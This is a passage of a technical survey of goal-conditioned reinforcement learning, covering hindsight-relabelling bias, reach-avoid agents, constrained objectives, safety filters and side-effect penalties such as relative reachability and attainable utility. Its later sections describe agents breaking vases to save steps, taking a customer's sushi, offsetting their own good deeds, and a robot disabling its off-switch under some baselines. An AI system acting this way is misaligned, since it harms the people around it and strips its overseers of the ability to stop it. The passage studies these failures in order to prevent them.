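Some theoretical work, such as that of Lei and colleagues, avoids the issue by treating arrival as permanent, so that a policy's value becomes a discounted probability of reaching the goal. This is convenient, but a real cart may not stop when it reaches the goal. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) notes that researchers interpret the value either as a distance in steps, with the episode ending on arrival, or as a scaled probability of being at the goal in the future, with no such ending. The distance interpretation can mislead when outcomes are uncertain. At γ = 0.99, the short route's value of 0.856 corresponds to a distance of about 15.5 steps, yet every trip either reaches the goal in 5 steps or never reaches it.

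### Goal rewards against distance penalties

Control engineers usually penalise the squared distance from the target at every step. If a machine starts 10 units away and approaches by 1 unit per step, the first three readings account for nearly two thirds of the total penalty, when the machine is still at least 8 units away. *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works* (Lawrence and Mesbah, 2025) argues for using the probability density of the next state at the target as the reward. For systems without randomness, it uses a bell-shaped reward, exp(−½‖x‖²), which is 1 at the target and almost 0 far away.

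Their main theorem relates the two objectives:

(1 − γ) · E[Σ γ^t log p_t] ≤ log((1 − γ) · E[Σ γ^t p_t])

The inequality holds because the average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. When the noise is Gaussian, log p is a constant minus half the squared distance from the target to the expected next state, so the left side is essentially the engineers' penalty and the right side is the goal reward. A good penalty score therefore guarantees a minimum level of goal reward. A high goal reward doesn't guarantee a good penalty score, because one very bad stretch can ruin the score of a policy that later spends most of its time at the target.

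Lawrence and Mesbah also show that, for a linear system with Gaussian noise, the policy with the highest goal reward beats every linear-quadratic regulator, the standard controller for squared penalties. But they compare the controllers by goal reward, so the result shows that the objectives differ, not which one an engineer should want.

Their experiment with a simulated double pendulum gives some practical support. They trained controllers to swing it upright, using each objective with two optimisers, Adam and SOAP. The bell-shaped reward with SOAP kept the pendulum up consistently, the squared penalty with SOAP balanced it briefly, and the squared penalty with Adam never stabilised it. This evidence comes from one system with known physics, and the training covered only 75 steps.

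Lawrence and Mesbah describe the aim as maximising the long-term probability of reaching a target, but their formula also rewards arriving early and staying. An agent that arrives after T steps and remains there scores roughly γ^T/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 the short route scores about 85.6 and the long route 81.8. Their argument supports goal rewards over distance penalties, but a robot trained on a goal reward would still cross the ramp.

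### Lucky episodes and hindsight

So far the robot has known the odds. If it learns them through hindsight relabelling, it will tend to overestimate its chances. An episode that ended in the ditch never receives the loading bay as its substitute goal. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this survivorship bias and derive its size from Bayes' rule. In simplified notation:

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

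The left side is how often s′ follows action a in data relabelled with goal g. P(g | s′) is the chance that relabelling will later pick g, given that the robot is in s′, and P(g | s, a) is the same chance given that the robot takes action a in s. The robot can't reach the bay from the ditch, so P(g | s′) is 0 there, and crossing the ramp always works in the data relabelled with the bay as the goal. An agent that learned only from these data would value the short route at γ⁵, which is 0.995 when γ = 0.999. The short route's true value is 0.896, so the long route is better at 0.980, but the robot would take the ramp.

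HER keeps the original goal for a fraction of transitions, typically one in five or one in nine, and these include failures. Schramm and colleagues show that in a continuous goal space this is enough in theory to avoid bias, if the critic receives the goal being pursued and the goal being scored as separate inputs. A substitute goal then almost never exactly matches the pursued one, so the data for the pursued goal are unbiased. But a neural network generalises between neighbouring goals, so overoptimistic data for nearby goals can still distort its estimates for the pursued one.

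Their remedy, USHER, trains a network to estimate how likely relabelling is to pick each goal, and uses the estimates to reweight the data. Reweighting can't restore an outcome that is missing altogether, so USHER mixes in goals drawn at random from the whole goal space. If α is the share of random goals, each transition gets the weight

W = P(g | s, a) / (α · P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) · P(g | s′))

With α at one half, which keeps the arithmetic simple, the ramp works out as follows:

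| Outcome | True chance | Share in relabelled data | Share with random goals added | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crosses | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.9 |
| Robot slides into the ditch | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 |

The last column recovers the true odds. Large weights make learning unstable, so Schramm and colleagues limit them, and got the best performance with a maximum of about 1.3. That limit would reduce the ditch's weight of 2 and leave some of the bias. Even a perfect correction only gives the robot an accurate estimate of E[γ^T], which at γ = 0.99 is still higher for the ramp.

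The bias had obvious effects in the experiments. On a small grid with a short path that had a 75% chance of disabling the robot, HER took the short path, while USHER and ordinary Q-learning went around it. In another task, one action sent the robot to a random place and froze it there for the rest of the episode. HER learned to choose that action every time, presumably because, in hindsight, each frozen robot had gone straight to its goal. A simulated car trained with HER ran a red light, while one trained with USHER waited. When a mobile robot had to throw a ball that wind might blow off course, USHER succeeded 75% of the time and HER 55%. On a physical robot whose shorter path might be blocked, USHER succeeded six times in ten and HER four, a difference of only two. USHER matched HER on the Fetch tasks, where the physics is deterministic and so there is no bias to remove.

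Agents that imitate their own relabelled episodes have a similar problem. An agent that had tried both routes equally often would take the short one in 0.9/1.9 ≈ 47% of its attempts at the bay, although the long route is better under the exact-timing criterion. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee that imitation can produce the best policy from past data alone applies only to deterministic environments. Policies that take a desired return as input can also learn to repeat actions that earned high returns only by luck.

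USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER. Its proof assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. The throwing task broke that assumption because the wind was fixed at the start of each episode and the robot couldn't observe it. USHER still did better than HER there, but it underestimated its own returns.

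## Constraints on the states visited along the way

In the push that missed its target, the block passed through (8, 5) and stopped at (12, 9). Suppose wet varnish covers the square between (7, 4) and (9, 6), and the block slides through it without slowing down, leaving a streak. A push around the varnish would leave no streak but could end with the block in the same place. As with the push along the table's edge, a goal defined as a set of final positions cannot distinguish the two pushes.

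In a *reach-avoid task*, an agent must reach a goal while staying out of specified states. Some hazards need no special treatment because they prevent the agent from reaching the goal. For example, a robot that falls into a ditch never gets to the loading bay. The difficulty comes from hazards that an agent can cross and still reach its goal. Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, point out that an earlier benchmark lacked this difficulty because its obstacles were solid. The robot arm had to go around them to reach its goal, so a method that learned to reach the goal would also seem to have learned avoidance.

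Hindsight relabelling counts the push that streaked the varnish as a success at reaching (12, 9), so an agent that imitates relabelled episodes will copy the streak. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) criticises this kind of imitation for using every episode only as a positive example, and adds negative feedback when the agent misses its original goal. But if (12, 9) was the original goal, the arm reached it and would get no negative feedback for streaking the varnish.

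Relabelling can mislead an agent even when the hazard ends the episode. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies agents whose only safety information is one bit recording whether a fall or collision ended the episode. Suppose one action leads to a fall five steps later, and another keeps the robot upright for fifty. If the program draws substitute goals from the steps in each episode without accounting for its length, the two actions receive comparable positive supervision. The agent may then linger in states close to failure, or reach its goal and fall soon afterwards.

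### Adding a flag to the goal

A memory bit like the one that recorded the barcode scan can also record an event that should not happen. A flag h starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the block enters the varnish. If φ returns the flag along with the position, then "at the mark, with h = 0" is an ordinary goal on the final state.

Relabelling now treats the push differently:

| Step | Block after the action | Flag h | Reward for (12, 9) with h = 0 | Reward for (12, 9) with h = 1 |
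|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | (8, 5) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | (11, 8) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | (12, 9) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The final state is (12, 9) with h = 1, so relabelling turns the push into an example of reaching (12, 9) through the varnish, a goal nobody will request. The first step is still useful, because the block reached (4, 2) cleanly. From step 2 onwards, every state reached has h = 1, so relabelling those steps can't produce an example of a clean arrival. If the patch lies between the arm and most of the table, early random pushes will produce few clean examples for the far side, and the agent will learn those goals slowly.

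The flag makes the varnish a dead end for every clean goal, so the same tradeoffs arise as with the ditch. If the delivery robot's ramp had a 10% chance of setting the flag, instead of a 10% chance of ending in a ditch, a robot with γ = 0.99 would still take the ramp to save fifteen steps. Once the flag is set, all policies score the same on the clean goal, so the agent has no reason to leave the varnish or even to finish the delivery.

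Counting the steps spent in the varnish would preserve the difference between one step and forty, and the goal could be "at the mark, with a count of at most 3". But hindsight replay, as Matthews and colleagues describe it, assumes that each state achieves exactly one goal. A block that arrives with a count of 2 satisfies the goal with a limit of 3, the goal with a limit of 5, and the plain goal of being at the mark. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) relabels recorded data with conditions that many states can satisfy, so the same data can train an agent for a family of such goals.

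### Hard limits, budgets and trade-offs

Instead of changing the goal, a designer can keep a separate account of harm. A *constrained Markov decision process* has a cost c for each step as well as a reward r, and a budget d for the total cost:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

Suppose a warehouse robot can take three routes past an area where people work. For simplicity, let γ be 1, the reward −1 per step, and the cost 1 for each step in the work area. The last three columns show the number of steps plus λ times the cost, where λ is a weight, and the robot chooses the route with the smallest total.

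| Route | Steps | Steps in the work area | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 2 | Total, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 | 4 | 14 | 18 | 90 |
| Along the edge | 14 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 34 |
| All the way round | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Under a *hard limit*, the robot may never enter the area, so it goes all the way round. With a *trade-off*, a person chooses the weight λ, and each of the three weights in the table gives a different route. With a *budget*, the person chooses d and the algorithm sets the weight. If d is 2, the best policy goes straight across on one trip in three and along the edge on the others. It averages 12.7 steps per trip, with exactly 2 of them in the work area. Each trip straight across takes twice that many steps in the work area, which is allowed because the budget limits only the average, not any single trip.

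The usual way to find such a policy is the *Lagrangian method*, which combines the two accounts into one expression:

L(π, λ) = E[Σ γ^t r_t] − λ(E[Σ γ^t c_t] − d)

The algorithm improves the policy for the combined reward r − λc, then raises λ if the average cost exceeds d and lowers it, though never below zero, if the average cost is under d. In the example, the robot goes straight across when λ is below 4/3 and along the edge when λ is just above 4/3, so an algorithm that considers one route at a time will alternate between the two routes. For any fixed λ, r − λc is an ordinary reward, so the budget adds only a search for the right λ.

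*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) sets the budget on the probability of a violation. The agent must reach a ball around a goal state in as few steps as possible while keeping the chance of breaking a constraint below δ. Equivalently, the flag can be set in no more than a fraction δ of episodes. Setting δ to zero gives a hard limit, which may be impossible to meet if every route has some chance of a violation.

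A sum can also hide a violation when the cost measures distance from danger. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, use a function h(s), unrelated to the flag above, that is negative in safe states and positive in forbidden ones. If an episode's readings are −0.8, −0.7, +0.1 and −0.9, they add up to −2.3, comfortably under a budget of zero, although the third state was forbidden. Their critic therefore estimates the highest reading still to come. Its training target is

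(1 − γ) · h(s′) + γ · max(h(s′), R(s′, a′))

where R is the critic's current estimate for the next state and action. A safe stretch later in the episode can't cancel a bad moment under this rule.

A designer who can't decide how to weigh the goal against the hazards might prefer to rank them, choosing the policy that best avoids the hazards from among those that reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, show that a standard algorithm for such rankings fails on a small maze with penalty tiles. The algorithm considers the tiles only when an action's value for reaching the goal meets a threshold. With discounting, if the threshold equals the reward at the goal, only the final step meets it, so the agent ignores the tiles everywhere else. Without discounting, every action meets it, and the agent need not go to the goal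 at all. Tercan and Prabhu's replacement adjusts the policy directly and tries to improve the lower-ranked objective without harming the higher one. In a maze where the agent could reach the goal without touching a penalty tile, four of ten training runs produced policies that succeeded at least 90% of the time, which is better than the standard algorithm but still poor for a small maze.

### Giving the agent a map of what to avoid

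If the varnish patch moves or grows, a flag or cost tied to the old patch is wrong. Goal-conditioned agents handle a moving target by taking it as an input, and they can do the same for hazards. Two earlier methods that Li and Zitnik compare with their own, Recovery-based Supervised Learning (RbSL) and Actionable Models with Lagrangian constraints (AM-Lag), do this in part by adding the centre of each avoid-region to the state. But the size of the region appears only in the cost function, and the number of regions fixes the length of the state vector. A larger region or an extra one therefore requires training a new agent.

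Li and Zitnik call their own agent the Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer (RADT). A decision transformer is a neural network, like those used for language models, trained to predict the next action in a recorded sequence of states and actions. In RADT, the sequence follows a prompt that contains a success indicator z, one token for each avoid-region and one for the goal, with markers to separate them. An avoid-region token lists the lower and upper bounds of a box, so the varnish patch would be (7, 4, 9, 6). The prompt can hold any number of boxes of any size.

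RADT learns from the movements of an agent that acts at random. The program relabels each trajectory's final state as its goal, as in the simplest form of HER, and then invents hazards for it:

1. It draws random boxes and sets z to 1 if every recorded state lies outside them, and to 0 otherwise.
2. It copies the trajectory and redraws the boxes until z has the opposite value.

For the push to (12, 9), one version might contain the box (7, 4, 9, 6), which the block entered, with z = 0. The other might contain (6, 0, 10, 3), which the block missed, with z = 1. The states, actions and goal are the same in both versions, so only the boxes can account for the difference in z. When the trained agent is deployed, z is always set to 1.

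This procedure is useful for dangerous tasks because nobody has to spill varnish to collect examples of a block crossing it. Like relabelling a goal, substituting an imaginary box is legitimate because it doesn't affect the physics. If real varnish gripped the block, the examples with z = 1 would still be accurate, since the block never touched the box, but those with z = 0 would show the wrong motion.

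### How well the avoid-regions work

Li and Zitnik tested RADT on 17 tasks in simulated robotics and cell biology. In one group of tasks, a robot arm had to reach a point without passing through a box, although it physically could. They trained RADT on boxes up to 0.16 wide and then tested it on larger ones without further training, but retrained the other methods for each width. The *normalised cost* is the share of an episode's steps that the arm spends inside the box.

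| Box width | RADT: cost | RADT: goals reached | AM-Lag: cost | AM-Lag: goals reached | RbSL: cost | RbSL: goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.049 | 98.9% | 0.011 | 95.0% | 0.362 | 99.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.164 | 98.3% | 0.255 | 95.5% | 0.571 | 100% |
| 0.24 | 0.409 | 100% | 0.457 | 96.4% | 0.701 | 100% |

The paper's headline result, a cost 35.7% lower than that of the best retrained baseline, matches the middle row. That is impressive for an agent that had never encountered a box of that size, but the arm still spent about a sixth of its time in the forbidden area. At the width all the methods had trained on, AM-Lag's cost was less than a quarter of RADT's. RADT's advantage is that it adapts to new specifications, so a user whose hazards never change might do better with AM-Lag.

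The results in mazes were similar. After training with three avoid-regions in a U-shaped maze, RADT was tested with five and spent 8.8% of its steps inside them, against 10.1% for a retrained AM-Lag. It also reached more goals, 85% against 76%. With twenty regions it still reached more goals, but it spent more of its steps inside the regions, 29% against 24%.

Dividing by the length of the episode makes the measure somewhat lenient. An agent that spends two of ten steps in a hazard scores 0.2, and one that spends two of forty steps there scores 0.05. Li and Zitnik chose this measure because a total would favour an agent that rushes through the hazard. But the total is the right measure for some hazards, such as radiation. For others, even one entry is too many, and the paper includes a stricter test in which any entry ends the episode as a failure. In the U-shaped maze, RADT failed 10% of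 the time with one region and 56% with five, compared with 51% for AM-Lag with five. Some crowded layouts may have had no clear path, so not all of these failures were necessarily the agents' mistakes.

In a simulation of 15 genes that control heart development in mice, the task was to steer a cell to a target state while avoiding an intermediate one. Li and Zitnik first ran RADT with no states to avoid, then told it to avoid the intermediate state it had visited most often. From one starting point, the agent took a longer path that always bypassed that state. From another, where chance played a larger part, it visited the state less often. In a third case, the cell started in the state to be avoided, and the agent left it after three steps instead of five. The agent reached the target every time.

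The third case shows the limits of the success indicator. Setting z to 1 prompts RADT for actions like those in recorded trajectories that stayed outside the boxes. RADT does not check whether such a trajectory exists from the current state, and it outputs an action even when none does. If the arm enters a box, z remains 1, a combination that never occurs in the training data. The indicator is still essential to learning. Without it, the cost for the smallest box rose from 0.049 to 0.629. Training only on successful avoidance, also without the indicator, gave a cost of 0.614, so the agent needs both examples of violations and a label that identifies them.

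Li and Zitnik argue that training without rewards or costs avoids having to weigh reaching goals against avoiding unsafe states. Their results still seem to depend on that trade-off, through both the training data and the choice of which agents to keep. When they replaced 30% of the random data with expert demonstrations that stayed well clear of the boxes, the arm avoided large boxes better, but the share of goals it reached at box width 0.24 fell from 100% to 79%. They also kept the saved version of each agent with the lowest cost among those whose success rate was within five percentage points of the best, a rule that gives up as much as five points of success for safety.

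### Avoiding mistakes during training

RADT's random data come from a simulator, where collisions do no damage. A robot that learns in the real world needs protection before it has learned what is dangerous. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues give it two policies, one that learns to reach goals and a safety policy trained beforehand in simulation. The safety policy ignores the goal and only tries to return the robot to a stable state. It takes over whenever its critics estimate that recovery would take too long in the worst 10% of outcomes, or that the robot would come too close to a forbidden state.

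They tested the method on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a given position, where a mistake means dropping the pole or running off the track. The worst run had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps, and some runs had none. The success rate was about 70%, compared with 98% for an agent that ignored safety, partly because the safety policy kept the cart away from some goals near the end of the track. A stricter threshold eliminated mistakes in every run but left many more goals out of reach. With a simulated drone, the method made at most seven mistakes in a million steps and reached almost as many goals as the agent that ignored safety.

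All the cart's mistakes under the preferred thresholds happened while the safety policy was in control, because it had taken over too late. The safety policy had probably had too little practice in those situations. The results depended heavily on the choice of pretrained safety policy. The method makes learning to reach goals much safer, but it requires millions of steps of pretraining in a simulator, where mistakes are part of the training. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues also tried adjusting the weight on the safety constraint during this pretraining, as a Lagrangian method would, but this was too unstable, so they fixed the weight at 100.

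An agent that is too cautious can fail to reach the goal. Quessy and colleagues train an agent on recorded examples of both reaching the goal and breaking the constraint, and then let it explore only where it expects to be safe. In a simple task of steering round a block, an agent with fewer than 125 demonstrations never learned to reach the goal. Each failed attempt shrank the region it considered safe, until it stayed at the start, where it satisfied the constraint by not moving. To fix this, Quessy and colleagues delete recent episodes from memory when the agent has been doing badly. This keeps the safe region from shrinking too far, and it reduced the number of demonstrations needed to 25. It also means the agent learns less from its failures, which is odd for a safety method, though it worked in this task.

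### Hazards that the state doesn't show

All these methods require a person to specify the hazard by writing the rule that sets the flag, the cost function, the distance h(s) or the bounds of a box. The specification does not cover harms that nobody names. For hazards that are hard to describe in coordinates, *AnySafe* (2025) accepts an image of the situation to avoid. A safety filter, which checks each proposed action and can override it, then treats any state that resembles the image closely enough as a failure. Someone still has to supply the image and calibrate the similarity threshold, much as the designer of FetchPush had to choose a tolerance for the goal.

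The agent's state must also contain the information that distinguishes a hazard from a safe situation. A hot stove ring may look the same to a camera as a cold one, and no box or image of the ring will separate the two. Many recent safety filters work on a *latent state*, a compressed summary of camera images that a neural network learns. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) identifies a central assumption of these filters, that the summary retains the features needed to recognise a violation.

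*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) shows how an overall error rate can hide the loss of such a feature. It compares filters calibrated to let through about 2% of all hazardous actions. One filter used a summary learned for planning, which didn't distinguish scenes that differed in the hazard posed by a block. This filter met the overall target, but it let through 15.3% of the hazards the block caused and refused 30% of safe actions. A filter whose summary was trained to preserve safety information let through 2.9% of those hazards and refused 16% of safe actions.

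## Side effects on what the goal does not mention

Someone who knows about wet varnish can describe it to the arm with a flag or a box, but a house contains more breakable things than anyone would think to list. Suppose a robot has to cross a living room to the door. The straight route takes 10 steps and knocks over a vase, while the route around the vase takes 12. If φ returns only the robot's position, both routes reach the goal. With γ at 0.99, the straight route scores 0.904 and the detour 0.886, so the robot breaks the vase to save two steps. The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change to the environment that the goal neither mentions nor requires.

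The owner could instead specify the whole final state, with the robot at the door and everything else as it was. That goal rules out a broken vase, but it also requires the clock to show the same time as at the start, the light to fall at the same angle and the owner to be sitting in the same chair. The robot can't move the sun back, so every policy fails the goal test and gets the same score, and breaking the vase again makes no difference to the score. Describing the room as it will be at the end doesn't help much, because the owner would have to know in advance where everybody in the house will be.

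Replacing the strict test with a penalty for each difference causes other problems. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) tested such a penalty in a simulated room where a toy train ran along a track. The agent immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is.

Final states also leave out any harm that the robot undoes before the end. A robot that blocks the fire exit for ten minutes and then moves to the door ends in the same state as one that never blocked it, so both satisfy the same goals, whether those goals specify one feature or all of them.

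### The outcome pump

A precursor to this problem is the *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969 as how to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is an early statement of the version that concerns goals. A woman is trapped in a burning building, and her child, who uses a wheelchair, can't go in to fetch her. The child has an Outcome Pump, a machine that makes chosen futures more likely by resetting time when other futures occur. Because the machine doesn't understand English, the child holds up a photograph for its scanners to identify the mother's body, and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The building then explodes and hurls her out, which increases her distance from the centre as the goal specified.

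In the terms used here, φ returned the mother's distance from the building but not whether she was alive. Adding "alive" to the goal would still leave out her injuries and everyone else inside. Yudkowsky divides genies into three kinds: those that can safely be told to do what the wisher *should* wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent.

Whether the pump would cause the explosion depends on its settings. People leave burning buildings with a firefighter far more often than through an explosion, so a pump that only required her to be 100 metres away within twenty minutes would probably produce an ordinary rescue. Requiring the same distance within five seconds would rule that rescue out. A reinforcement learning agent lacks even this bias towards ordinary outcomes, because it picks whatever scores highest, by however small a margin.

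### Penalties for lost options

In the late 2010s, several researchers looked for a penalty that would protect the vase without anyone having to mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward as

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here s′ is a *baseline* state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measures of deviation rest on *reachability*:

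R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps from state x to state y. This is the discounted success of the best policy for the goal y, which is what the critic of a goal-conditioned agent tries to estimate.

Earlier work on safe exploration required only that the agent stay able to return to its starting state. The corresponding penalty, 1 − R(s_t; s₀), discourages breaking a vase. But if the task is to make an omelette, breaking the first egg makes the starting state permanently unreachable and raises the penalty to its maximum of 1. After that, the agent can break vases without increasing the penalty.

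*Relative reachability* averages the loss over all the states that the agent might want to reach:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s, and |S| is the number of states. A room with three positions for the robot and one vase, intact or broken, has six states. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the robot can reach all six while the vase is intact, since it can break the vase. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only three, so the penalty is 3/6.

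Krakovna and colleagues tested the difference in a gridworld, a small simulated floor of squares, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. The agent can't return to the exact starting state after either push, so the older penalty is the same for both, and with that penalty the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

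The measure penalizes each additional breakage less than the one before. With several independent vases, each breakage halves the number of states still in reach, so the penalty is 1/2 for the first, 1/4 for the second and about 1/1,000 for the tenth. A robot that has to break one vase therefore has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state, perhaps using weights learned from human feedback, because people value some states far more than others. Another remedy would be to count goals such as "vase 7 is intact" instead of whole states, which would make the penalty the same for every vase. Either way, a person again has to decide what matters, though in broader terms than a list of hazards.

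### What the robot's effects are compared with

A penalty that uses the starting state, the obvious baseline, also counts changes the agent did not cause. In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state with the dish intact, so it takes the dish off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues, who designed the gridworld, call this *interference*. It works against the penalty's purpose, because the agent changes the world to stop someone else from changing it.

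| Baseline | Comparison state | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the robot began | The robot takes the sushi away before the customer can eat it |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the robot had never acted | The robot rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to be smashed |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be now if the robot had skipped only its latest action | The robot opens a door, leaves it open and lets the wind knock a vase over |

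The second row describes *offsetting*. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have fallen off the end of the belt, so the vase counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. It penalizes the robot once for lifting the vase off the belt, and from then on the intact vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this baseline in a later version of their paper and found that relative reachability then did well on the sushi, belt and box tasks.

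A comparison that covers only one step misses delayed harm. For example, a vase dropped from a tall building is still intact a moment later. Both groups therefore use *inaction rollouts*. The program simulates the robot doing nothing from now on, once with its latest action and once without it, and compares the two futures.

Rollouts don't solve the open-door case in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). The robot must open the door to go to the shop, and a vase will break if the door stays open. The robot is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline treats a broken vase as the default outcome, so it gives the robot no reason to go back and close it. The paper therefore recommends the older inaction baseline, which rewards closing the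 door. But closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both return the world to the course it would have taken without the robot. A baseline that rewards the first will tend to reward the second, unless something else in the objective distinguishes harms from benefits.

"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. A car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing at any moment. As the 2018 paper points out, spilling coffee on the seats therefore doesn't increase a penalty that compares the car with the wreck that doing nothing would produce. Following the road would be a better baseline, but somebody has to specify that for each kind of task.

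### Attainable utility

*Conservative Agency* replaces the list of reachable states with a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. Its method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), penalises any change in the agent's ability to earn them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is the best return the agent could earn under the auxiliary reward R_i after taking action a, and ∅ is doing nothing. The agent maximises R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s), where scale(s) is the sum of Q_i(s, ∅) over all i. If there is one auxiliary reward for reaching each state, this comes close to relative reachability.

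Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random. A random reward contains no information about vases, but damage tends to reduce what an agent can achieve under many different rewards. Without this broad effect, the agent would need an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to protect the right object, but five were enough in these gridworlds.

The method was run on five small tests, first in full and then with its features removed one at a time. The full version, which planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, passed all five. It kept a crate out of a corner, avoided a person pacing up and down, left an off-switch alone, didn't put a vase back on a belt after rescuing it, and didn't stop a pallet on its way to a person. With the starting state as baseline, it stopped the pallet and disabled the switch. With the inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back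 on the belt.

The formula uses an absolute value so that it penalises increases in the robot's ability to earn rewards as well as decreases. A robot that disables its off-switch becomes more able to earn almost any reward, so a penalty on decreases alone, like that in relative reachability, doesn't discourage it from doing so. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalising increases also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

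The weight λ can prevent the agent from doing its task. In these tests the episode ends at the goal, and every auxiliary return then falls to zero. This makes the penalty equal to the scale it is divided by, so the net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. That is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67, and if λ is above 1 the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In the 2018 experiments on relative reachability, β was chosen less realistically, as the value that scored best on a measure the agent couldn't see. That measure included whether the box had ended up in the corner, so an owner who hadn't thought about the box couldn't have supplied it.

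### Future tasks and the goal-conditioned value function

The 2020 paper starts from a reason for minding side effects at all: the owner may want something else done later in the same room. A robot that has broken the vase can't be asked to put flowers in it. After the current task, the agent imagines receiving a second one, drawn from a distribution F over goal states, and earns an extra reward for being well placed to do it:

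r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V_i(s), with V_i(s) = E[γ^{N_i(s)}]

N_i(s) is the number of steps the best policy takes to reach goal i from state s. D is 1 when the episode ends. Before that, it is 1 − γ, the chance of stopping at any given step. If F contained only the starting state, this reward would be the same as the old reward for reversibility. The paper instead includes every state in F, with equal probability.

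This version would still take the customer's sushi, since some future task might involve it. To prevent that, the program imagines a second robot that has done nothing since the start, and the agent earns the reward for goal i only once both robots have reached it:

V_i(s, s′) = E[γ^{max(N_i(s), N_i(s′))}]

The idle robot can't produce the sushi after the customer has eaten it, so that task adds no reward whatever the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in deterministic worlds, an agent with no other reward then gains nothing by departing from the baseline. In those worlds, the incentives are the same as those of relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

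Both methods need the values of many goals, which a goal-conditioned value function provides. Krakovna and colleagues trained a small network of the kind Schaul and colleagues introduced and compared it with exact calculation. The numbers below are interferences or side effects per episode. In the last two columns, the robot collects coins among two or three boxes, which it can push into places it can't move them back from.

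| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned values | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The method with learned values prevented most of the damage and could run in settings where the exact method couldn't, but it was still far from reliable, since the agent broke the vase in one in eight episodes. Without the idle robot, the agent with learned values interfered with the sushi in about two thirds of episodes.

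Hindsight relabelling alone would train such a network badly, for the same reason it failed to show the risk of the ditch. Once the vase is broken, every substitute goal has it broken too, so the network would get no training from that point on goals where the vase is intact. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this gap by drawing training goals from states the agent had visited at any time.

A single goal can't easily replace the penalty. If the baseline is the starting state, a designer could calculate the loss for every state and set the goal "at the door, with a loss of at most 0.1". This is a valid goal set, but specifying it requires first computing the values of all the other goals, and it treats a loss of 0.09 as no worse than none. If the baseline is inaction, the state would also need to record the time, because the comparison state changes from step to step.

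*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a related idea to a robot that moves blocks. When told to move block A to a red area, a short-sighted planner first puts another block, F, in the blue area, and the robot has to move F again before it can do its next task. A planner that estimates the cost of future tasks puts F elsewhere, which takes slightly more work now. The benefit depends on knowing which kinds of tasks will follow, and treating every possible state as equally likely to be the next goal is a crude guess at what a household will want.

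### Larger worlds

These gridworlds have at most a few boxes and one obvious way to go wrong. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) presented a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, while fragile green patterns that aren't part of its reward grow nearby. *SafeLife 1.0* cautioned that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

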